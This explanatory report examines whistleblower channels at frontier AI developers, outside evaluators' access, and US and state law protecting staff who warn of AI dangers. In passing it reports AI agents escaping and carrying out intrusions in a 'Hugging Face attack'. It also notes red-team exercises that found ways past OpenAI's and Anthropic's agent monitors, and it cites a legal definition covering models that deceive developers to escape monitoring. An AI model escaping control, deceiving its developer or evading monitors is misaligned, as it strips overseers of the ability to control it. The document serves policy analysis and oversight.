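California law separately requires frontier developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous channel and monthly updates, whatever their policies promise.

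### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from international standards and the European Union's whistleblower directive, and added some about AI. Each policy's overall score is the average of its scores on five groups of items.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
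|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The differences between the top three are too small to mean much. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI promises this in its policy. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, although those deadlines apply only to misconduct. Scoring those two items 0 and changing nothing else would lower OpenAI's average to about 4.6.

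The scores also depend on how much a company discloses as well as the quality of its policy, because the institute gave 0 wherever it had no information. xAI's policy may therefore be better than its score suggests. Google earned its 5.6 largely with survey answers that outsiders can't check against the policy. The zeros in the fourth row are more informative, because they apply even to the companies that disclosed most. None of the five earned a point for tracking how reports turned out, how often reporters suffered retaliation or whether reporters were satisfied. Meta earned its 2 for training staff.

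A good score doesn't guarantee good treatment. Meta has obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she signed a non-disparagement agreement, and the institute concluded that Meta undermined a reasonable policy by enforcing the agreement. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its assessment of OpenAI doesn't cover the October dismissals.

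AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with Transparency International's principles for reporting systems and the European directive, with help from lawyers and academics. It had made 13 recommendations on the original three-page version from 2024. AIWI found in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the 13-page revision at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived.

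AIWI thinks OpenAI's policy is the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's, but it found no right of appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with an outcome, and no reporting on how well the system works. It also doubted that employees could enforce the promise not to retaliate where no law already protected them. AIWI called its assessment of the document preliminary, and a company may do more in practice than it writes down.

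A policy also does little for staff who have never read it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's rules. AIWI campaigns on the subject, so an independent survey would be more convincing. A company could also easily survey its own staff by asking where they would take a concern about the chief executive.

### When the investigator answers to the person complained of

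Internal channels are weakest when the complaint is about someone with power over the people who investigate it. AIWI found in December 2025 that reports of a policy breach at Anthropic went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. An analyst who thought a launch broke the policy would therefore be complaining to one of the two people who had approved it. If she complained about Kaplan himself, her report would go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic revised its policy in March 2026, but the Future of Life Institute still gave it 0 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

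Meta's planned protocol has a similar flaw, because reports will end up with the chief AI officer, who leads model development. At OpenAI, misconduct investigators check for conflicts of interest, but then report to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. OpenAI may send a safety concern to the Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive can reject the group's recommendations. The institute urged OpenAI to remove that power.

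OpenAI also lists its Global Security Investigations team among the places where staff can report misconduct. The same team questioned the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Companies commonly have one team investigate both wrongdoing and leaks, and the two require similar skills. But an employee who wants to report an executive may hesitate to go to a team that recently asked her colleagues to unlock their phones.

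Company lawyers have a conflict of interest. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, warns that they must act in the company's interest and needn't pass a complaint on to the government. An analyst can mistakenly believe that a sympathetic company lawyer represents her.

One argument for letting insiders investigate is that the Responsible Scaling Officer can understand a disputed test result in an afternoon, while an outside lawyer might take a month and still misunderstand it. A board committee could get both independence and expertise by receiving complaints directly and hiring a technical expert to advise it. Dissenters would also need a right to appeal to that committee, because otherwise lower-level staff could decide that a complaint wasn't worth the directors' time.

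People may still be able to work out who made an anonymous report. OpenAI says it can't access data that would identify people who use its hotline anonymously. But if only six people have seen a test result, and one of them argued about it with an executive last week, the executive will probably guess who reported it. An anonymous report is safest when many people know about the problem, in which case a colleague may also be willing to put their name to it.

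### Evaluators as a second route

A dissenter whose findings were rejected by an executive may still reach an outside evaluator, which can read her analysis and publish its own view. METR did something close to this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An analyst who put her objection in such an internal review could reach an outsider without leaking anything.

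METR had also run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. This is useful because readers can learn whether a redaction mattered without seeing what the company removed.

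OpenAI gave METR narrower access that summer, limiting the Hugging Face inquiry to one week of events. In a later pilot, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR had found several vulnerabilities in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's monitoring was unusually poor.

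METR disclosed in October that OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could publish from the pilot. OpenAI had a plausible reason, since a detailed description of how to evade a monitor would help people or models evade it. But outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous detail or an embarrassing one unless the evaluator is free to tell them.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the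 redacted material.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

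OpenAI agreed terms with four evaluators in November. It had already made a broader promise on 29 September, when its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies undertook to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord's four commitments "morally binding", but they are voluntary, so an analyst couldn't go to court to enforce them. A company could arguably meet the commitment on outside evaluation by commissioning a small study from a reviewer that needs permission to publish. Koch, who leads AIWI, and two co-authors argue that the dismissals two days after the accord, including that of METR's contact at OpenAI, show why self-policing is dangerous. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, although its inquiry had started before the accord.

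Companies still choose who reviews them. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies provide free access to their models. METR therefore doesn't have to worry about losing fees, but it still depends on companies inviting it back. Its role can also sound more significant than it is. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it hadn't meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

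### May staff speak to evaluators freely?

Anthropic employees can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

Two of these exceptions could matter a great deal to a dissenter. An Anthropic employee who shared Mikita Balesni's concern about less monitorable designs could tell METR that she was worried, but could not describe the design. The exception for privileged information is reasonable, since companies need to consult their lawyers in private. But a developer that involved lawyers in its safety studies to keep them confidential, as former Meta researchers say Meta did, could withhold a risk analysis from METR. METR could guard against this by asking for a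 list of the safety studies that the company had withheld as privileged.

OpenAI's policy lets staff report to "outside authorities" without telling the company first, but that term covers bodies such as regulators, the police and Congress, not outside evaluators such as METR. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google 10 for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 0. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. The policy dates from January 2026, which supports OpenAI's claim that written rules existed before the autumn dismissals, but it doesn't show how the company applied them to people whose job was to talk to evaluators.

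The three dismissed researchers wrote in their open letter, quoted by Financial Express, that "fear and unclear rules" were hampering safety work. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. Both statements could be true if formally assigned staff feel safe and others don't. OpenAI could settle the matter with a page listing who may talk to which evaluator, about what, and on which app.

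Staff also need to be able to talk to evaluators without a manager present. The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's team at Anthropic has desks in the building and can presumably talk to people over lunch. When an evaluator visits for scheduled meetings, the company decides who attends.

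### Help from outside the company

Several organisations help people decide what to do, though none can order a company to delay a model or give someone back her job.

- **AIWI** runs a Contact Hub that connects staff with specialist non-profits and lawyers who work without charge, and it offers grants towards legal defence. Through its Third Opinion service, an employee can anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information. An expert can tell her whether a type of failure is dangerous, but can't check a measurement that she isn't allowed to describe.
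- **Psst**, a non-profit for technology workers, has an encrypted online safe where they can deposit an account of a problem. It can look for others with a similar concern, so that nobody has to come forward alone. In a team of five, there may be no one to match, and depositing company documents could itself breach a confidentiality agreement.
- **The Signals Network** supports selected whistleblowers with legal advice, psychological care and help in dealing with the press. This is most useful to someone whose disclosure is public or soon will be, and of less use to an analyst who hopes to settle an argument quietly.
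- **Specialist lawyers** can tell her which laws cover her concern, keep what she says confidential and approach a regulator for her. Some take a share of any government reward instead of a fee, so they have less reason to accept a case in which the model is dangerous but nobody has broken a law that pays rewards.

AIWI recommends seeing a lawyer before escalating anything serious, even inside the company. It cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, but that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so.

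Suppose 100 people report wrongdoing and 20 suffer retaliation. If the percentages applied to this group, 19 of the 75 who started internally would suffer retaliation (about 25%), compared with one of the 25 who went straight to the commission (4%). The true difference could be much smaller, because the two percentages describe different groups of people. But some difference is likely, since an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The National Whistleblower Center uses such evidence to urge caution about internal channels. Its leader, Stephen Kohn, represents people who report to the commission, so he has both experience of the problem and a professional interest in that advice.

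### The routes in order of risk

For an American analyst who still works at the company, a rough order from least to most risky would be:

1. Consult her own lawyer, or put a general question to an outside expert, using her own phone and computer. Her employer need never know.

2. Write the objection into the risk analysis. This is part of her job, and at Anthropic such comments eventually reach the board.

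3. Talk to an evaluator whom the company has authorised her to talk to, on an approved system and within the written limits. The evaluator may publish, but can't stop the launch.

4. Use the anonymous hotline. The risk is low if dozens of people know about the problem and much higher if three do.

5. Report to a regulator through a lawyer. This can be safer than the hotline if a law clearly protects the report, but many dangers from AI break no law.

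6. Complain about an executive under her own name. She can then explain the evidence and answer questions, which makes the complaint more persuasive, but the executive is likely to find out.

7. Give confidential information to an evaluator without clear permission, or to a journalist. OpenAI (2026) reminds staff that its confidentiality agreements still forbid them to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. She could lose her job and face a lawsuit even if she is right about the danger.

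The best order depends on the company and the concern. A named complaint to a chief executive who welcomes criticism may be safer than an anonymous one to a company that tries to identify the author. Going up the list one step at a time may also take longer than the launch schedule allows. If the company plans to release the model in ten days, a safety review with no deadline may end after the release, so the dissenter would do better to see a lawyer on the first day and take the concern to the board committee on the second.

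## What does United States law protect?

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report that their employer broke the law. An AI risk analyst often has no violation to report, because few statutes limit a model's capabilities or specify how a developer must test it. In most states, her employer can fire her for warning a government agency about a danger that is legal.

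Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this gap with the Hugging Face attack. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the agents' escape and warned the government, because before the escape OpenAI was only running a poorly guarded test.

Congress has closed similar gaps for other workers. Federal civil servants can report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" under the Whistleblower Protection Act, and railway workers can report a hazardous condition whether or not it breaks a rule. But Congress has legislated one industry at a time, often after a scandal, and has passed no such law for AI.

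### Fraud and government contracts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud against shareholders. It applies mainly to publicly traded companies, so it covers employees at Google and Meta now and would cover those at OpenAI and Anthropic once those companies go public.

Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a policy analysis by AIWI and another non-profit. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of a listed company's private contractors. An AI developer that supplies listed companies might count as such a contractor, but lower courts have been reluctant to apply the ruling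 to every supplier.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also protects workers at unlisted companies if they report a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay them a reward. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the example of "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. The commission has settled charges against two investment advisers over this practice. The False Claims Act lets a worker sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of any money recovered.

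These laws protect an analyst who reports that her company lied about its safety work, but give her little protection if she reports only that the work is bad. A company can therefore reduce its staff's protection by making fewer promises to investors about safety.

Another federal law, which protects employees of federal contractors, may already help some AI staff. Gitau and colleagues cite it as a model for covering outside evaluators. The reports it protects include those about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as well as violations of law, and a parallel statute for defence contractors has the same wording. Employees of frontier developers that sell to federal agencies could therefore be protected when they report a danger that isn't illegal. This is uncertain because most of the other protected reports concern the contract itself, and a court might require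 the danger to be connected with what the government bought. A Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), would strengthen protections for contractors' staff.

### General state laws

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has a whistleblower statute that covers every kind of employer. It protects an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. California courts also allow people to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but the policy must rest on a statute or a constitutional provision, so a danger that breaks no law usually falls outside that rule as well.

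New York's statute is broader. It covers a practice that a worker reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also protects former employees and individual contractors. A worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She doesn't have to if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and won't act.

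New York protects reports of this kind of danger, and Illinois has done so since January 2025, though Sayidali and colleagues name only New York as an exception among the states. Most staff of the largest developers work in California, so neither law helps them.

New AI laws can extend older whistleblower protections without mentioning whistleblowers, because each new duty creates another violation that staff can report. New York's RAISE Act, which will regulate frontier developers from January 2027, has no whistleblower section, but employees in New York can report violations of it under the state's general whistleblower statute. The same applies in Illinois to duties under SB 315, the state's law on frontier developers. A California bill that OpenAI came to support in 2026 would require outside audits. If it became law, employees could also be protected for reporting that a developer deceived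 an auditor.

### Whom California's SB 53 covers

In September 2025, California adopted a law that protects some reports of dangers that aren't illegal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

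LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the law's definition of a covered employee ambiguous. An analyst who tests models for hacking ability is almost certainly covered, and a researcher who works on monitoring models probably is too. Jacob Coxon, who built models at Anthropic, probably wasn't covered. An engineer who notices a strange message board while repairing a server may not be covered either, although she could be the first to see that agents have escaped.

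Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Developers use contractors for some of their testing, so a contractor could find the same flaw as an employee and have less protection for reporting it.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a violation of its rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Other employees can report these violations under the general statute, but they have no equivalent right to report a danger that is legal.

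The rules for developers make some company promises enforceable. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. So if OpenAI's framework promised monitoring and its executives skipped that monitoring, any of its California employees could report this as a suspected violation of law.

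But a framework can permit what an analyst objects to. If it lets the chief executive accept whatever risk remains, doing so isn't a violation. A vague framework, such as one that promises "appropriate" monitoring, can also permit the conduct. A precise framework gives staff more to report, so a company that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to write a loose one.

### How large a danger must be

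SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
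- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Several known warnings from OpenAI's staff would fall outside this definition. The flattering version of GPT-4o, the planned "adult mode" and the decision not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account all raised real safety questions, but not of this kind or scale. Five separate incidents that each killed 40 people wouldn't count either, despite the total of 200 deaths.

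The Hugging Face attack was the type of event the law describes, a cyberattack that agents carried out without effective supervision. Its known damage, mostly intrusions, copied code and exposed secrets, would be hard to value at $1 billion. But an employee who had warned of it beforehand would have needed to show only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophe could happen, and agents able to break into one company might have broken into a hospital network.

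The threshold applies to the damage an incident could cause, not to the expected loss. An analyst who thinks a test has a 2% chance of causing $3 billion of damage may have identified a catastrophic risk, even though the expected loss is only $60 million. If another analyst is almost certain that a test will cause $900 million of damage, the expected loss is nearly 15 times as large, but the damage is below the threshold. The law doesn't specify how likely an incident must be for the risk to count as "material", so the first analyst can't be sure that 2% is enough.

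### To whom staff may report, and what follows

A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list excludes journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, and California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to that office. She can still report a violation of law to the office under the general statute, but she would be safer reporting a danger that breaks no law to the attorney general.

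Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger meets the law's description. The company must send her monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If she accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share them with that person.

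California law gives an overruled analyst a route to the board that most company policies don't guarantee. OpenAI's policy lets reviewers decide whether to pass a safety concern to directors, but the law requires the company to share reports that meet the legal standard. However, quarterly reports may reach the board too late. If an executive rejects a warning on 2 January and the launch is on 20 January, the company could send the report to directors in March and still obey the law. The exception for accused executives is also limited, because it lets the company withhold the report from them but the section doesn't require it to.

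An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the contributing-factor test. She can ask a judge for a temporary order, such as reinstatement, if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider how the case might frighten her colleagues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. A temporary order could be valuable to an analyst whose knowledge of an unreleased model will be out of date by the time of a trial.

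If an analyst wins her case, the court can award her legal fees. SB 53 doesn't specify damages, so she has to claim them under other California law. Its penalties of up to $1 million don't cover retaliation. The law is therefore better at getting a dismissed analyst back to work quickly than at making the dismissal expensive for her employer.

SB 53's ban on contracts that silence covered employees also extends to company policies, and developers must tell those employees about their rights.

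### Has anyone used it?

Outsiders can't yet tell how many people have used SB 53's protections since they took effect in January 2026, because staff reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals each year of the staff reports his office has reviewed. A low total could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid, or that their companies deal with problems internally, since the totals won't include reports made through a company's own channel.

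The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October are the most obvious people who might bring a claim. Mikita Balesni's work on monitoring suggests that he was a covered employee, and OpenAI's chief scientist was in the chat channel where Balesni raised his concern. He would still have to show that a less monitorable model posed a specific and substantial danger, not just that the industry was moving in a dangerous direction. The harm he fears would be large enough to meet the law's threshold, because he thinks AI could kill everyone. But he says OpenAI cited disclosures to outside safety organisations as its reason for no longer trusting him, and SB 53 doesn't protect those disclosures.

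### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress (2025) as S. 1792. It would protect a worker who reports any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
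- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

She would only need to reasonably believe that one of these had occurred. She wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law, as Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

The danger standard is much lower than California's. It comes from the law for civil servants, under which courts consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), an appeals court accepted a police chief's warning that too few officers were patrolling a busy parkway. Road accidents are far from a catastrophe, but she could point to a particular place and a specific problem. Someone who warned only that AI was advancing too quickly would have much more trouble meeting the standard.

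| | California's SB 53 | New York's general law | S. 1792, not yet law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Employees and contractors, present or former |
| Which legal dangers may they report? | Those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Failures to respond appropriately to substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses |
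| To whom? | Attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can act | Supervisors and public bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues who can act |
| What can they win? | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other state law | Reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal fees |

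A worker would first complain to the Labor Department, using the procedure for airline staff who report safety violations. If the department hadn't issued a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. An employment contract couldn't require her to give up these rights or send the dispute to private arbitration first.

As Gitau and colleagues read the bill, a worker has six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from when she learned the relevant facts if that is later, up to a maximum of ten years. But she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the airline procedure allows only 90 days for that. Unless Congress clarifies how the limits fit together, a worker who relied on the six years might lose her claim after 90 days.

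### What critics would change

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but would remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that this wording would require a worker to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, which no comparable federal law requires. An employer could then point to any response, even a superficial one, as proof that the law didn't protect her.

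They somewhat overstate the burden, because an analyst would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. She could probably show this in a case like that of the two OpenAI employees, who warned about monitoring and got a reply about the release schedule. The bill's wording is a bigger problem for someone who reports a danger before anyone has had a chance to respond. An analyst who finds a flaw and promptly tells her manager is doing what companies ask of their staff, but she isn't reporting a failure to respond, so the bill might not help her if the manager dismissed her the next day.

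The bill also does not cover violations of state law. An employee who told a federal agency that her company had broken California's rules would have no claim under the bill unless she could also point to a federal violation or a danger. California law would protect her if she worked in California, but an employee in another state might have no protection.

Outside evaluators would also have little protection. The bill would bar employers from punishing people they pay, but a METR researcher works for METR, not the developer. If she reported that a developer had hidden bad test results, the developer could respond by ending METR's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a developer gives access to a private system under a written agreement.

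Double back pay may also fall short for staff who receive much of their pay in shares. Suppose a dismissed researcher would have earned $400,000 in salary and $1 million in newly vested shares over the following year. She would lose $1.4 million, but double back pay would come to only $800,000 if a court counted just her salary. Counting the shares as well would raise it to $2.8 million. Gitau and colleagues say that courts haven't settled how to treat unvested shares, and want the bill to include them in back pay.

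They would also add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, protection for people whose visas depend on their jobs, and a right to go public if other routes fail or the danger is imminent. The fine would influence a company's decisions most, because a developer with revenue of $20 billion could owe $200 million for one violation, while even double back pay for a senior researcher is a small expense.

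### The bill's progress through Congress

S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, which Grassley does not chair. In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but it was still pending in late 2026.

Grassley has tried two ways to bypass the committee. On 24 June 2026 he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons filed the proposal as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call the text nearly identical to S. 1792 and think the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. It was one of more than 200 amendments filed that day. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that it was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that the Senate could take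 it up but was not yet debating it.

In late September he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but that any one senator can block. It didn't pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report serious incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million a day. Sayidali and colleagues rank the draft's whistleblower protections below those in Grassley's bill.

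Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, contains the safety rules for the most powerful models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

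It isn't clear how the federal override would affect whistleblowers. California's general whistleblower statute would probably survive because it applies to every employer. It already protects reports of federal violations, so staff could use it to report breaches of the new federal rules. SB 53's protections are more vulnerable because they cover only frontier developers and do not apply where federal law overrides them. Safety staff in California could lose their anonymous reporting channel and their right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. If Congress also passed S. 1792, they would gain a lower threshold for reporting dangers and better compensation, but would still lose the channel. If Congress passed only the override, with weak protections of its own, they could be worse off than they are now.

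### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. SB 53's whistleblower section might survive under the new version as a stricter rule, but it is hard to say which law is stricter when one covers more people and the other offers an anonymous channel.

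Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, and much of the argument was about exports of AI chips to China. If the final text doesn't include Grassley's amendment and S. 1792 doesn't pass by other means, its supporters will have to reintroduce it after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, has won a House seat, and his plans include whistleblower protections for AI staff, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm warns that divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain, since a Republican president can veto what a Democratic Congress passes. Whistleblower protection has a better chance than most AI bills because Republicans and Democrats wrote it together. But if it becomes part of a larger package, it could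 be delayed until Congress agrees on state laws.

### One disclosure under each law

Suppose an analyst in San Francisco works for an unlisted frontier developer. She finds that the company doesn't monitor its models during hacking tests and tells an executive, who replies that the tests have to finish on time. She then writes to California's attorney general. The company has broken no law, and its safety framework includes no promise to monitor tests. She thinks a model's escape could cause up to $200 million of damage and shut down some clinics' computers, but expects nothing worse. The company fires her for writing the letter.

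| Law | Does it protect her? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, because she isn't reporting fraud and the company isn't listed | The company lists its shares after telling investors that it monitors every test |
| Dodd-Frank | No, for lack of a securities violation | The company misleads investors, and she writes to the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Federal contractor law | Possibly, if the company has a federal contract | A court requires the danger to be connected with that contract |
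| California's general law | No, because nothing she reports is illegal | The framework promises monitoring |
| SB 53 | No, because the damage she foresees is too small | She has reason to fear more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| New York's general law | No, because she works in California | She works in New York |
| Illinois's general law | No, for the same reason | She works in Illinois |
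| S. 1792 | Probably, if Congress passes it | A court finds the danger too vague or the executive's reply adequate |

The same evidence and letter would probably give her a claim in Manhattan but quite possibly none in San Francisco. Even in New York, she would need to identify a particular danger, such as "These agents can break into ordinary company networks, and nobody would notice for a day." A general statement like "Unmonitored AI is unsafe" probably wouldn't be specific enough.

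She could also improve her position in California without misstating the risk. If she has grounds to fear that a small share of escapes would cause more than $1 billion of damage, she should include that possibility in her letter along with the most likely outcome. She should also check what her company has published. If its framework commits it to monitoring high-risk activity, even in a single sentence, her complaint about a danger could also count as a report of a violation, which the general statute protects.

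The best protection for this disclosure today may come from the federal contractor law, which Congress didn't write with AI in mind. A lawyer would need to find out what the company sells to the government. An analyst relying on that law would do better to write to the inspector general of the agency that buys from the company, because the statute lists that official as a recipient. Protection can depend as much on who receives the disclosure as on the danger it describes, and most analysts wouldn't know this before writing.

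### Objections from the companies' side

Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, because an analyst explaining why a model is dangerous may have to describe how it works, and that description could be worth billions to a rival. SB 53 addresses this by limiting who can receive reports, keeping reports out of public records, and requiring the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

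S. 1792 has no similar safeguards. It would let a worker take her information to any member of Congress, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in a debate. Congress could meet the objection by naming an office with secure systems and technical staff to receive sensitive reports. The bill also creates a problem for the worker because it protects only "lawful" acts. The federal exception that lets people give trade secrets to officials covers suspected violations of law, so a company might argue that revealing a secret about a danger that breaks no law was itself unlawful. Congress could solve this by adding a sentence that extends the exception to reports under the new law.

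Employers can also object that the bill's terms are vague. The bill would apply to any employer, not just frontier developers, and it defines AI broadly enough to include many ordinary business programs, although it excludes common products such as word processors. Decades of court rulings have interpreted "substantial and specific danger", but "appropriately respond" has no comparable history. Companies and campaigners both object to that phrase because it leaves employers unsure how much they must do to avoid a claim and workers unsure when they have one.

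Another objection is that an employee who expects to lose her job could make a safety complaint to protect herself. The contributing-factor test, which is easier for workers to meet, makes this more tempting. Gitau and colleagues would go further and have courts presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

Some innocent employers would then have to defend themselves because of coincidence alone. Suppose a company dismisses 60 people a year for ordinary reasons, and a tenth of its staff make a protected report in any 90-day period. If the dismissals and reports are unrelated, about six of the 60 will have made a protected report in the 90 days before their dismissal, and the law would presume that the company retaliated against all six.

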